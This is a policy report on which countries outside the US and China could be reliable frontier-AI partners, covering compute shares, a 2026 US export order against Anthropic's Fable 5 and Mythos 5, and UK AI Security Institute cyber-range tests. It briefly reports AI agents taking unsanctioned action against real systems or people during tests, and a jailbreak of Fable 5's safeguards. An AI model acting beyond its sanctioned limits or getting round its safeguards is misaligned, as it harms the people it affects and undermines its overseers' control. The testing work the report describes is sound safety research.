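# Which countries outside the United States and China could be reliable partners in frontier AI, and what holds them back

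## What frontier AI work needs, and what makes a partner reliable

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time and the research, training and testing that produce them. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of these models, but many other countries contribute by making the machines that print chips, generating electricity, providing capital, testing models for dangers or educating researchers. A middle power is a country with real economic or technical weight but no frontier developer. Whether middle powers can be dependable partners matters to American companies, which cannot get everything they need at home, and at least as much to the middle powers themselves, whose industries and public services increasingly depend on models that others control.

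*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in Californian law, which defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). By outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, no developer headquartered in the United Kingdom, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates or Canada had trained such a model. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada are boundary cases because they build and release general-purpose models, but both fall below the threshold. The threshold will become outdated as training runs grow, but for now it clearly separates frontier developers from the rest.

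### Compute, weights and tests

Training a model takes compute, meaning specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity that runs them. The chips process vast amounts of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. A leading training run can last more than 100 days, but the weights are stored in files that a thief could copy in a small fraction of that time. The thief could then run the model on far fewer chips than the training took, or retrain it to remove the refusals its developer built in. The owner would have no way to recover the stolen copy.

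Frontier developers mostly keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers. API access was the most common form of release in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models that Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) classified. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run, alter and keep the model. No government can switch off a copy that a ministry in Tokyo or Berlin already holds. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), Chinese open-weight models come close to the frontier at very low cost, which weakens the commercial case for building another general model from scratch. Open-weight models do not end dependence, since the next version may be closed or may never be released.

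Pre-deployment testing means examining a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Testers might check whether it can help a novice develop a biological weapon, break into a computer network or get around limits set by its operators. Several governments have founded AI security or safety institutes to do this work. Testing needs little compute compared with training, but it requires a developer willing to give outsiders access to an unreleased model, sometimes with its safeguards off.

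### How compute and models divide

The newest estimate of who has the chips is in *Geopolitics of AI*, a page by the research organisation Epoch AI that tracks AI by country. In October 2026 it calculated from customs records that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, put it at 78% of newly acquired compute in the first half of 2026. The report also put China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, but this overstates its share of compute because its chips are weaker.

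*Capability club*, an early 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, gives an older figure that leaves a smaller share for the middle powers, with the United States and China together holding around 90% of supercomputing capacity. That fits Epoch AI's May 2025 count of large chip clusters, which put about three-quarters in the United States and 15% in China. The 10% left for other countries is based on clusters that researchers could locate, while the 18% is based on the flow of chips through customs, so the gap between them is no evidence that anyone is catching up.

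A chip's location also doesn't determine who controls it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) notes that people in other countries can use many AI supercomputers through cloud services. Ownership is even more concentrated than location. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a new data centre in a middle power may well belong to one of them.

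Models divide in much the same way. ECFR counted 73 cutting-edge models from the United States and China in 2024 and 13 from the rest of the world. For 2025, Stanford HAI credited 50 notable models to the United States, 30 to China, five to South Korea and one each to Canada, France, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. Later figures from South Korea's science ministry, cited by Brookings, were 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. Both counts use a list to which Epoch AI keeps adding past models, which probably explains the difference. The list also includes models for their historical importance or citations, so not every model on it is at the frontier. Training compute is even more concentrated. In a chart by Dror Poleg, based on the same database with data to August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

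### Four kinds of work

A middle power can help build models, supply inputs (chips, chipmaking tools, electricity or capital), test models and help secure them against theft and misuse, or train people. A country may suit one kind of work and be a poor choice for another. For example, a state with spare electricity and a sovereign wealth fund can help a company that needs data centres, but perhaps not one that needs a team of experts on biological weapons.

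Building is the hardest, and the figures above suggest that no middle power can do it at the frontier alone. Several already have a strong position in supplying inputs. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (May 2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that AI chip production had become the limit on how fast companies could add compute. This gives a firm that makes memory chips or lithography machines more leverage than its share of the world's data centres would suggest.

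### The five tests

Five questions apply to every country: what it contributes, whether it has the means, whether it can keep secrets, whether its law permits the work, and whether it keeps its commitments.

| Test | Evidence in a country's favour | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | A product, skill or resource with few substitutes | Offers that other countries can match easily |
| Means | Data centres in operation, money already spent, staff in post | Pledges without budgets, sites without a grid connection |
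| Secrecy | Vetted staff, secure sites, a record of handling allies' secrets | Thefts, diverted chips, rival states' access to the same sites |
| Law | Statutes and licences that clearly allow the work | Disclosure duties or bans that collide with it |
| Commitments | Agreements that outlasted a change of government | Reversed policies, missed payments, sudden new conditions |

How much each criterion matters depends on the work. An institute that tests unreleased models can manage with modest compute but not with poor security. An electricity supplier needs to know very little about the models. But if a data centre holds model weights, the host's security matters as much as its power price.

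Evidence about secrecy is also the weakest, because unnoticed thefts leave no record and a country with no known thefts may simply not have looked for them. Trade statistics sometimes provide indirect evidence. Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The mismatch is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. It doesn't prove that any particular shipment was smuggled, but it is relevant to judging how well a country enforces export controls, the laws that require government permission before listed goods or knowledge go to foreigners.

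The legal test does not cover defence and national-security rules, which are the most likely to govern the sensitive part of a partnership. Schwab and colleagues left them out of their comparison because governments often do not publish them.

Whether secrecy should decide which countries make reliable partners depends on what governments come to think AI is for. According to AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), if the United States and China treat advanced models as weapons and share them only with a trusted circle, a middle power must be both indispensable and visibly trustworthy. It would need hardened data centres, enforced export laws and well-guarded weights. If they treat AI more like oil, a country mainly needs something to sell so that it can pay for access. American policy has reflected both views at the same time.

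Partner countries can also apply these tests to the United States. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography systems, wafers, production equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors need, and they depend on American processors, models and cloud services. Brookings treats this mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides. The fifth test is the most relevant for a partner assessing Washington, which in June 2026 ordered the American developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. A country making a ten-year investment that depends on American access needs to judge whether that access will last as long.

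### What middle powers can do about their position

Many governments say they want sovereign AI, meaning control over the AI they depend on, either by owning it or by securing its supply. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) sets out four strategies for this and the drawbacks of each.

A country can make itself necessary by specialising in one part of the supply chain. The standard example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. But the country must invest heavily on a guess about which part will matter in the 2030s, and successful companies attract foreign buyers. Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014 for about $500 million, and Chatham House now considers the sale a major strategic loss for the United Kingdom.

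A country can also align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States, and offer money, energy and location in exchange for early access to its technology. This is the fastest route, but it leaves the country little room if the superpower changes its priorities, and it shuts the country out of the rival bloc's technology. Chatham House advises governments that choose this route to get the terms in writing, including the conditions under which either side may suspend them, and to keep enough experts at home to judge what they are buying.

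Countries can spread the cost of frontier AI by pooling resources with peers. The European Union is the most developed example, and proposals for a joint frontier laboratory would extend this. Pooling works best when members face the same threats, trust one another and can enforce discipline, but these conditions are hard to meet. EU states still rely overwhelmingly on American cloud companies, and Chatham House does not expect the Union to lead at the frontier.

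Hedging means buying from several suppliers and building at home only where independence is essential. Japan and Singapore have the engineers for it. But joining incompatible systems is expensive, and a country can still become dependent on one vendor without noticing. If it mixes American, Chinese and European technology, all three suppliers may distrust it.

Chatham House wrote for the middle powers, and an American lab looking for a partner would rank the four strategies differently. An aligned country is the easiest to work with. A country that hedges may be a good customer but a questionable place to keep model weights, particularly if Chinese equipment runs in the same building. No single strategy therefore gives a country both the most freedom and the most trust, though several of these governments want both.

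Brookings argues for keeping that freedom. It says middle powers cannot match the leaders in every area and should not cut useful ties, but should hold enough capacity of their own, and be able to switch suppliers easily enough, that depending on others does not make them subordinate. It proposes focusing on AI for factories, power grids, hospitals and other critical systems, where buyers care who operates the technology and under whose law. Governments would create the market by committing part of their own purchasing to these systems. Public bodies in the EU alone spend about €2 trillion a year on purchases.

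Brookings acknowledges that the effort would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the likeliest European and national funds could provide tens of billions. It also acknowledges that Washington might respond with conditions on chip licences or pressure through its security alliances. The Japanese project that Brookings would build on plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it within reach of American law. Preserving choice seems easier to justify as insurance than as a route to the frontier, and Brookings does not claim that it is such a route.

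### An invented example

Suppose that a laboratory in San Francisco lets a government institute in a middle power test a model three weeks before its release.

The laboratory first has to decide what to share. At a minimum, it lets the institute question the model through an API, and the weights never leave the United States. For better tests, the institute also needs a version without safeguards, the laboratory's own test results, and perhaps some account of how it trained the model. At most, the laboratory puts a copy of the weights on the institute's machines. The institute also gives the laboratory sensitive information. Its questions about weapons may draw on classified knowledge, and its report on how to defeat the safeguards would be valuable to anyone who wanted to misuse the model.

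An unreleased commercial model is ordinarily a trade secret, not a state secret, so a list of named people and signed confidentiality terms may be enough for routine tests. If the questions or results include classified material, the institute's staff and any laboratory employees who read the full report need clearance from their own governments. The two governments also need an agreement to recognise each other's clearances. Without one, the laboratory may learn that its model failed a test but not be allowed to see why.

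Under American export-control law, the laboratory may also need a licence to send the model or the knowledge behind it abroad, if Washington has put either on a control list. It may need one even to show them to a foreign tester in the United States, because US law treats that as a "deemed export". If the tester has a third nationality, the need for a licence can come up again. The institute's own country has laws on official secrets, personal data, freedom of information and computer misuse. Computer misuse is a practical concern, since Schwab and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events, across ten test runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. The contract should settle who stops such a test, who tells the victim and who pays.

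A change of government in either country could disrupt the tests. A new administration in Washington could require a licence where none was necessary before, which would stop the tests immediately, even if the laboratory wanted to continue. A new government in the partner country could cut the institute's budget, replace its leaders or press it to publish what it had promised to keep confidential. The institute would have little to fall back on, because the laboratory takes part voluntarily and can withdraw. Schwab and colleagues found no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU that obliges a model's developer to submit to evaluation, and almost none of the testing bodies had power to act on their findings.

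If a partnership breaks down, the laboratory can close an API account in a minute, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights and would have to trust officials it has never met to delete it. A new partner should therefore expect to start with an API account and wait a long time for anything more.

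## What the United States offers its partners and what it can withdraw

In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop serving its two most capable models to foreigners anywhere. The order applied to British and Japanese users just as it did to Chinese ones. The government lifted it after eighteen days, but it remains the most useful evidence of how far partner countries can rely on American models.

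### The Fable 5 order

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company offered it only to vetted institutions. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, they were meant to find and repair flaws before attackers could exploit them. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. The company had built it on the more capable Mythos 5, which stayed restricted, and had added safeguards to stop people from using it for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards before the release. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told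 Reuters the government had also approved the release.

At 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, he wrote, the company needed a licence to export the models to any country or release them to any foreign person "wherever located" (News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, 2026).

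Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its other models stayed available. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that a narrower block would have been difficult because customers registered with an email address and did not state their nationality, and anyone can disguise their location with a commercial VPN. The order also did not stop an American from questioning the models and forwarding the answers abroad.

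Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The immediate cause seems to have been a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that Amazon researchers had reportedly found. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak gave users a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read code and repair the flaws in it. It also said other public models could do the same.

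Officials did not publish their evidence, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's account. But according to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own assessment of the risk. Anthropic and the government were already in dispute. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had then labelled it a supply-chain risk. Foreign governments cannot tell how much this dispute influenced the order. If it did, partners should worry about that more than about the jailbreak, because good security at home would not protect them from a dispute between Washington and their supplier.

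Lutnick removed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff use Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the approved organisations as American ones that operate and defend critical infrastructure, so this step did not give foreign governments access. On 30 June he ended the licence requirement, and Fable 5 began to return to users worldwide the next day. Lutnick said publicly that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

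In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*). The Commerce Department reserved the right to bring back the licences if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

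Stanciuc reports that Commerce cleared both models at once, but the Atlantic Council says that Mythos 5 remained confined to approved US organisations. Both accounts could be right if the department dropped the licence requirement and Anthropic promised to limit who received Mythos 5. That would also explain why foreign institutions were still waiting for it later in the summer.

### How export law reached an online service

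The order applied to foreigners inside the United States through the deemed-export rule. Under the Export Administration Regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens and lawful permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that Kessler heads, usually sets licence requirements through published rules. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a requirement immediately and without public comment. BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence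 applications, and that the June order had not gone through interagency review. So the State Department, which handles relations with allies, had no guaranteed say in the order.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert consulted by Reuters said Commerce had never used this power before. The other is a rule against supplying military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to base a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds.

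The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the weights never leave the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The vote suggests that members thought BIS lacked this power.

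The government has two plausible replies. The first relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. If a rival with enough access can copy the model's abilities this way, access might amount to releasing the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak because BIS has said that potential access is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code.

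The second reply is that the model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include instructions for a cyberattack. But this would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not reliably block such answers, and the two sides disagree about whether they can.

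The government's position is stronger for employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the technology. Rozenshtein warns that such a control could keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem and, over time, make it hard for American developers to hire abroad.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. A ruling in its favour would help foreign users of online models, but perhaps not for long, since Congress could still pass the remote-access bill. It would do little for a partner that wants to hold a copy of the weights, because the legal case for controlling weights is much stronger than the case for controlling online access.

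### How partner governments reacted

The European Commission first responded that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, called for cooperation on frontier AI and said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*). The Commission then raised the matter with the White House. National politicians were blunter. Gabriel Attal and Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands were among those who called for AI sovereignty (AI Frontiers, 2026, *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*). These three agree on little else, so the demand is likely to survive a change of government in either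 country.

Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify, according to Bloomberg's *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models* (2026). Geist (2026) argued that Canada should seek a legal assurance that Washington would judge Canadian firms by the same security requirements as American ones or, failing that, access ahead of other allies. Canada already shares intelligence with the United States through the Five Eyes alliance and helps defend North American airspace, but neither arrangement kept its access open.

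City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* recounts that Downing Street lobbied the White House for an exemption for several days, and that a source told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment. That was one unnamed person's opinion, and later reports overstated it as a formal American answer. But US officials also indicated that any relief would probably apply globally, and Fable 5 returned to all countries on the same day. Britain did not regain access earlier, despite its close security relationship with the United States and its institute's work testing the same model.

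India's main fear was that a sudden cutoff from American AI could paralyse long-term projects, public utilities and financial systems. OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026) records this fear and an American assurance on 25 June that access would continue. Less than two weeks later, *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reported that the Indian IT ministry was testing critical code with other frontier models and speeding up work on Indian ones instead of waiting for Mythos 5. The ministry evidently did not think it could plan on the assurance alone.

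### Who can use the restricted cyber models

Fable 5 is a commercial product, and most of its foreign users regained access within three weeks. Access to Mythos matters more for judging a security partnership, because a government can use it to find security flaws in its own networks before an enemy does. The developer must consent to such access and, since June, the US government has had to at least tolerate it.

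Before the order, foreign access was growing. The UK's institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the original Mythos, and Canada's cyber defence agency received access through Anthropic's trusted-partner programme. In early June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 organisations in some fifteen countries. It sought operators whose failure would do great harm. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimates that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* repeats a Financial Times list that includes Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, along with NATO and the chipmakers Samsung and SK hynix. Anthropic has not confirmed the full list.

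The Financial Times also named ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, but ENISA had probably been promised access and did not yet have it when the order came. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic was about to give the agency access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) describes ENISA both as still negotiating and as having lost access. Business Standard's later article, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), supports the view that ENISA was still negotiating. It reports that the offer led to months of argument over the type and scope of access, which the American restrictions then complicated.

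The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA had also begun testing GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched only a week earlier, as Bénin Web TV's *IA : l’ENISA teste GPT-6 Astra et Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports. But Anthropic had by then produced a newer version, Mythos 5.1, and ENISA did not receive it.

Britain's position had weakened too. Its institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, although it did test GPT-6 Astra. The British government did not criticise Anthropic and said the two still worked closely together. If Anthropic itself decided to leave Britain out, partners have to worry that developers, as well as Washington, could withhold access. Working with more than one developer gives some protection, since in September both agencies could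 examine OpenAI's newest model even though they lacked access to Anthropic's.

### Exports, Pax Silica and the chip tiers

The US government restricts some models, but it is also trying to sell American AI abroad. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. The program invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of chips, data-centre equipment, cloud services, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees, political risk insurance and technical help. A country with money but few AI engineers can get a working system quickly by buying one of these packages.

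But the packages must comply with US export controls, so they don't protect a buyer from an order like the one in June. A country that buys a complete package also has more to lose. If an American model goes offline, a country that has bought only chips can run an open-weight model on them, but one that has also bought the models, cloud service and applications may have to replace most of the system.

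The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 as a group of countries that cooperate on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. The early signatories included Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel, Australia and the United Kingdom. The United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026 and India in February. The Netherlands, where ASML is based, attended the founding summit but did not sign there.

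The Pax Silica Declaration is a political statement. It can help its signatories coordinate investment or agree on which suppliers to trust, but they cannot go to court to demand chips or access to a model. The June order showed that membership offers little protection. Britain, Japan, South Korea and India all belonged to Pax Silica by then, but Lutnick's letter exempted none of them.

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last days in January 2025, did distinguish between partners. It sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips. The eighteen close allies in the top tier could buy almost without limit. They included Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea but only ten of the 27 EU states, among them France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. The other seventeen, including Poland, were in the middle tier with India and the United Arab Emirates.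 Countries in that tier faced national caps of roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, although approved companies could exceed them. China, Russia and other adversaries made up the bottom tier. The rule also put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the export control list.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Mayer Brown more cautiously calls the change a policy of not enforcing the rule. Either way, the rule's tiers no longer limit what India or Poland can buy, and Washington has dealt with the largest buyers case by case, as with its chip licences for the Gulf.

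India and the seventeen EU states had good reason to welcome the change. But under the tiers, a country planning a data centre could look up its position and its limit in a published rule. The current approach is usually more generous but harder to predict. The table below shows what partners can obtain under it and how secure each offer is.

| American offer | What the partner gains | How Washington can limit it |
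|---|---|---|
| Online access to public models | Frontier abilities without building a data centre | A letter to the developer can end access within hours |
| Access to restricted cyber models | Early knowledge of flaws in critical systems | It can press the developer to approve only US organisations |
| Chips | Computing power on the partner's own territory | It can refuse licences for more, but installed chips keep working |
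| Complete export packages | A working system with US government financing | Export controls still apply to each part |
| Pax Silica | A place in talks on supply chains | It has made no promise of supply that it would have to break |

### The case for a US-led partnership

Some researchers want the United States and its allies to replace these separate offers with a formal partnership in frontier AI. They argue that American developers and the allies that supply chipmaking tools, memory and materials depend on each other, and that the developers also need more electricity and expert testers. Export controls on China work much better when allied suppliers apply them too. In a partnership, the allies would provide these inputs, enforce common export rules and guard any model weights they received. In return, the United States would guarantee them access to the models.

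Both sides would save money, since the allies would not have to spend tens of billions of dollars copying what American companies already do. Cooperation could also improve safety, because countries that share a secure lead have less reason to race one another, and a group of them can examine a dangerous model more thoroughly than one government can.

The strongest objection is that the United States could withdraw its side of the bargain in an evening, while its allies would need years to reverse theirs. An ally that joined would align its export laws and probably scale back its own model-building. It would be relying on a US guarantee, and the June order is a fair test of how reliable such a guarantee would be.

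The order can reasonably be seen as an error that Washington soon corrected. Commerce was hurriedly using an untried power against a company the administration was already fighting. A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. The order covered two models out of many and ended in less than three weeks. The administration also had commercial reasons to end it, and those reasons will still apply next time. Rozenshtein noted at the time that a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. Members of the House raised similar concerns about competitiveness in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), which Representative Liccardo's office published.

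Commerce corrected the order but kept the power behind it. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in Trump's executive order of 2 June. Under that order, developers may voluntarily show the government a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early access. In late June, OpenAI had already limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Restricting access this way needs no export order and causes much less outcry. A foreign government could be left off the list of approved customers without any public decision to challenge.

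AI Frontiers argues that American restrictions on frontier models would have come eventually, though few people expected them so suddenly. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) emphasizes the policy reversals more, and calls the American approach volatile and harmful to global safety and governance. The two views are compatible, because any US government will want some control over who uses models as they become better at hacking, and this one has not yet settled on a method.

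The order therefore looks like a poor use of a lasting power. Partners can expect access to ordinary commercial models most of the time, because American companies want the revenue and the government wants the exports. They should expect much less access to the models that matter most for security, which even close allies may wait months for or receive only in an older version. A ministry can sensibly run its office software on an American model if it has tested a replacement, but it would be reckless to let the defence of a power grid depend on a model it could lose overnight.

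A partnership could reduce this risk if the United States accepted limits on its own discretion. The Atlantic Council proposes that Congress require public criteria for restricting a model, a written finding of broad and ongoing harm, notice to congressional committees within 48 hours, and the expiry of emergency orders after 30 days unless the government renews them with new evidence. Under those rules, the government could still have issued the June order and kept it in force just as long. The proposals would also give companies an appeal, but they include no role for allied governments. An ally would also need protections such as advance warning, a presumption that vetted agencies keep their access during a dispute, and time to move critical systems to another model. Until Washington offers terms like these, its partners have good reason to keep paying for alternatives, including the proposed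 joint laboratory, even when the American model is better and cheaper.

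## The United Kingdom: a government that tests frontier models

Britain's strongest claim to be a partner in frontier AI is the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, often before release. Companies don't have to submit their models to it. Britain also has much less to offer in chips, electricity or model-building.

### How the AI Security Institute works

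Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election, renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025, and kept it again when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister. Its survival is good evidence on the fifth test, since many research bodies do not survive even one change of government.

The institute is well funded for a testing body. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its American counterpart's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly one-eighth of AISI's, which implies that AISI receives about $80 million. It may get more from the £500 million announced in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), but that sum also has to pay for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.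 The institute had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, some recruited from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and it has an office in San Francisco, close to the companies whose models it tests.

Developers give AISI access voluntarily. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI for several years, signed a research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026. For its cyber tests, it usually wants a model without the safeguards that customers get, because an attacker might get round them. OpenAI says AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*. The prime minister received the findings before the public did.

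The institute publishes a good deal, including results that embarrass named companies. It also releases software tools and a regular report on trends in AI abilities. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes that report as evidence without policy recommendations. But developers can refuse access, so they presumably have some influence over what the institute publishes. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, told Andy Burnham in November that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) does not name the evaluator, so it may not have been the institute, but any outside tester could face the same problem.

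### The simulated network attacks

In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated company network for practising attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the takeover in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No earlier model had completed it. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

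The simulated company was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it network access. The model failed to complete a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the office computers, so the failure is little evidence of whether it could attack the machinery.

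Until then, outsiders had relied mostly on Anthropic's account of what Mythos could do. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *that mythos moment what really happened and why it matters* credits the institute with confirming part of the company's claims and dispelling the most extreme fears. Governments need both kinds of finding to decide how urgently to repair their networks, and few countries could have produced them.

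AISI then received a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version had finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With only ten attempts, chance alone could explain the rise from three to six on The Last Ones, but the success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. A partner therefore has to keep receiving new versions to test, so it matters that Anthropic did not give Britain Mythos 5.1 to test before releasing it.

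The institute has trouble keeping its tests hard enough. It spent five months building a tougher cybersecurity range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it announced that two models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours and $168 of computing.

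Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many caveats. The range had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an attack, and one standard Windows defence was turned off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models start closer to their target than AISI intended. This makes the result less impressive, but it cannot explain why GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

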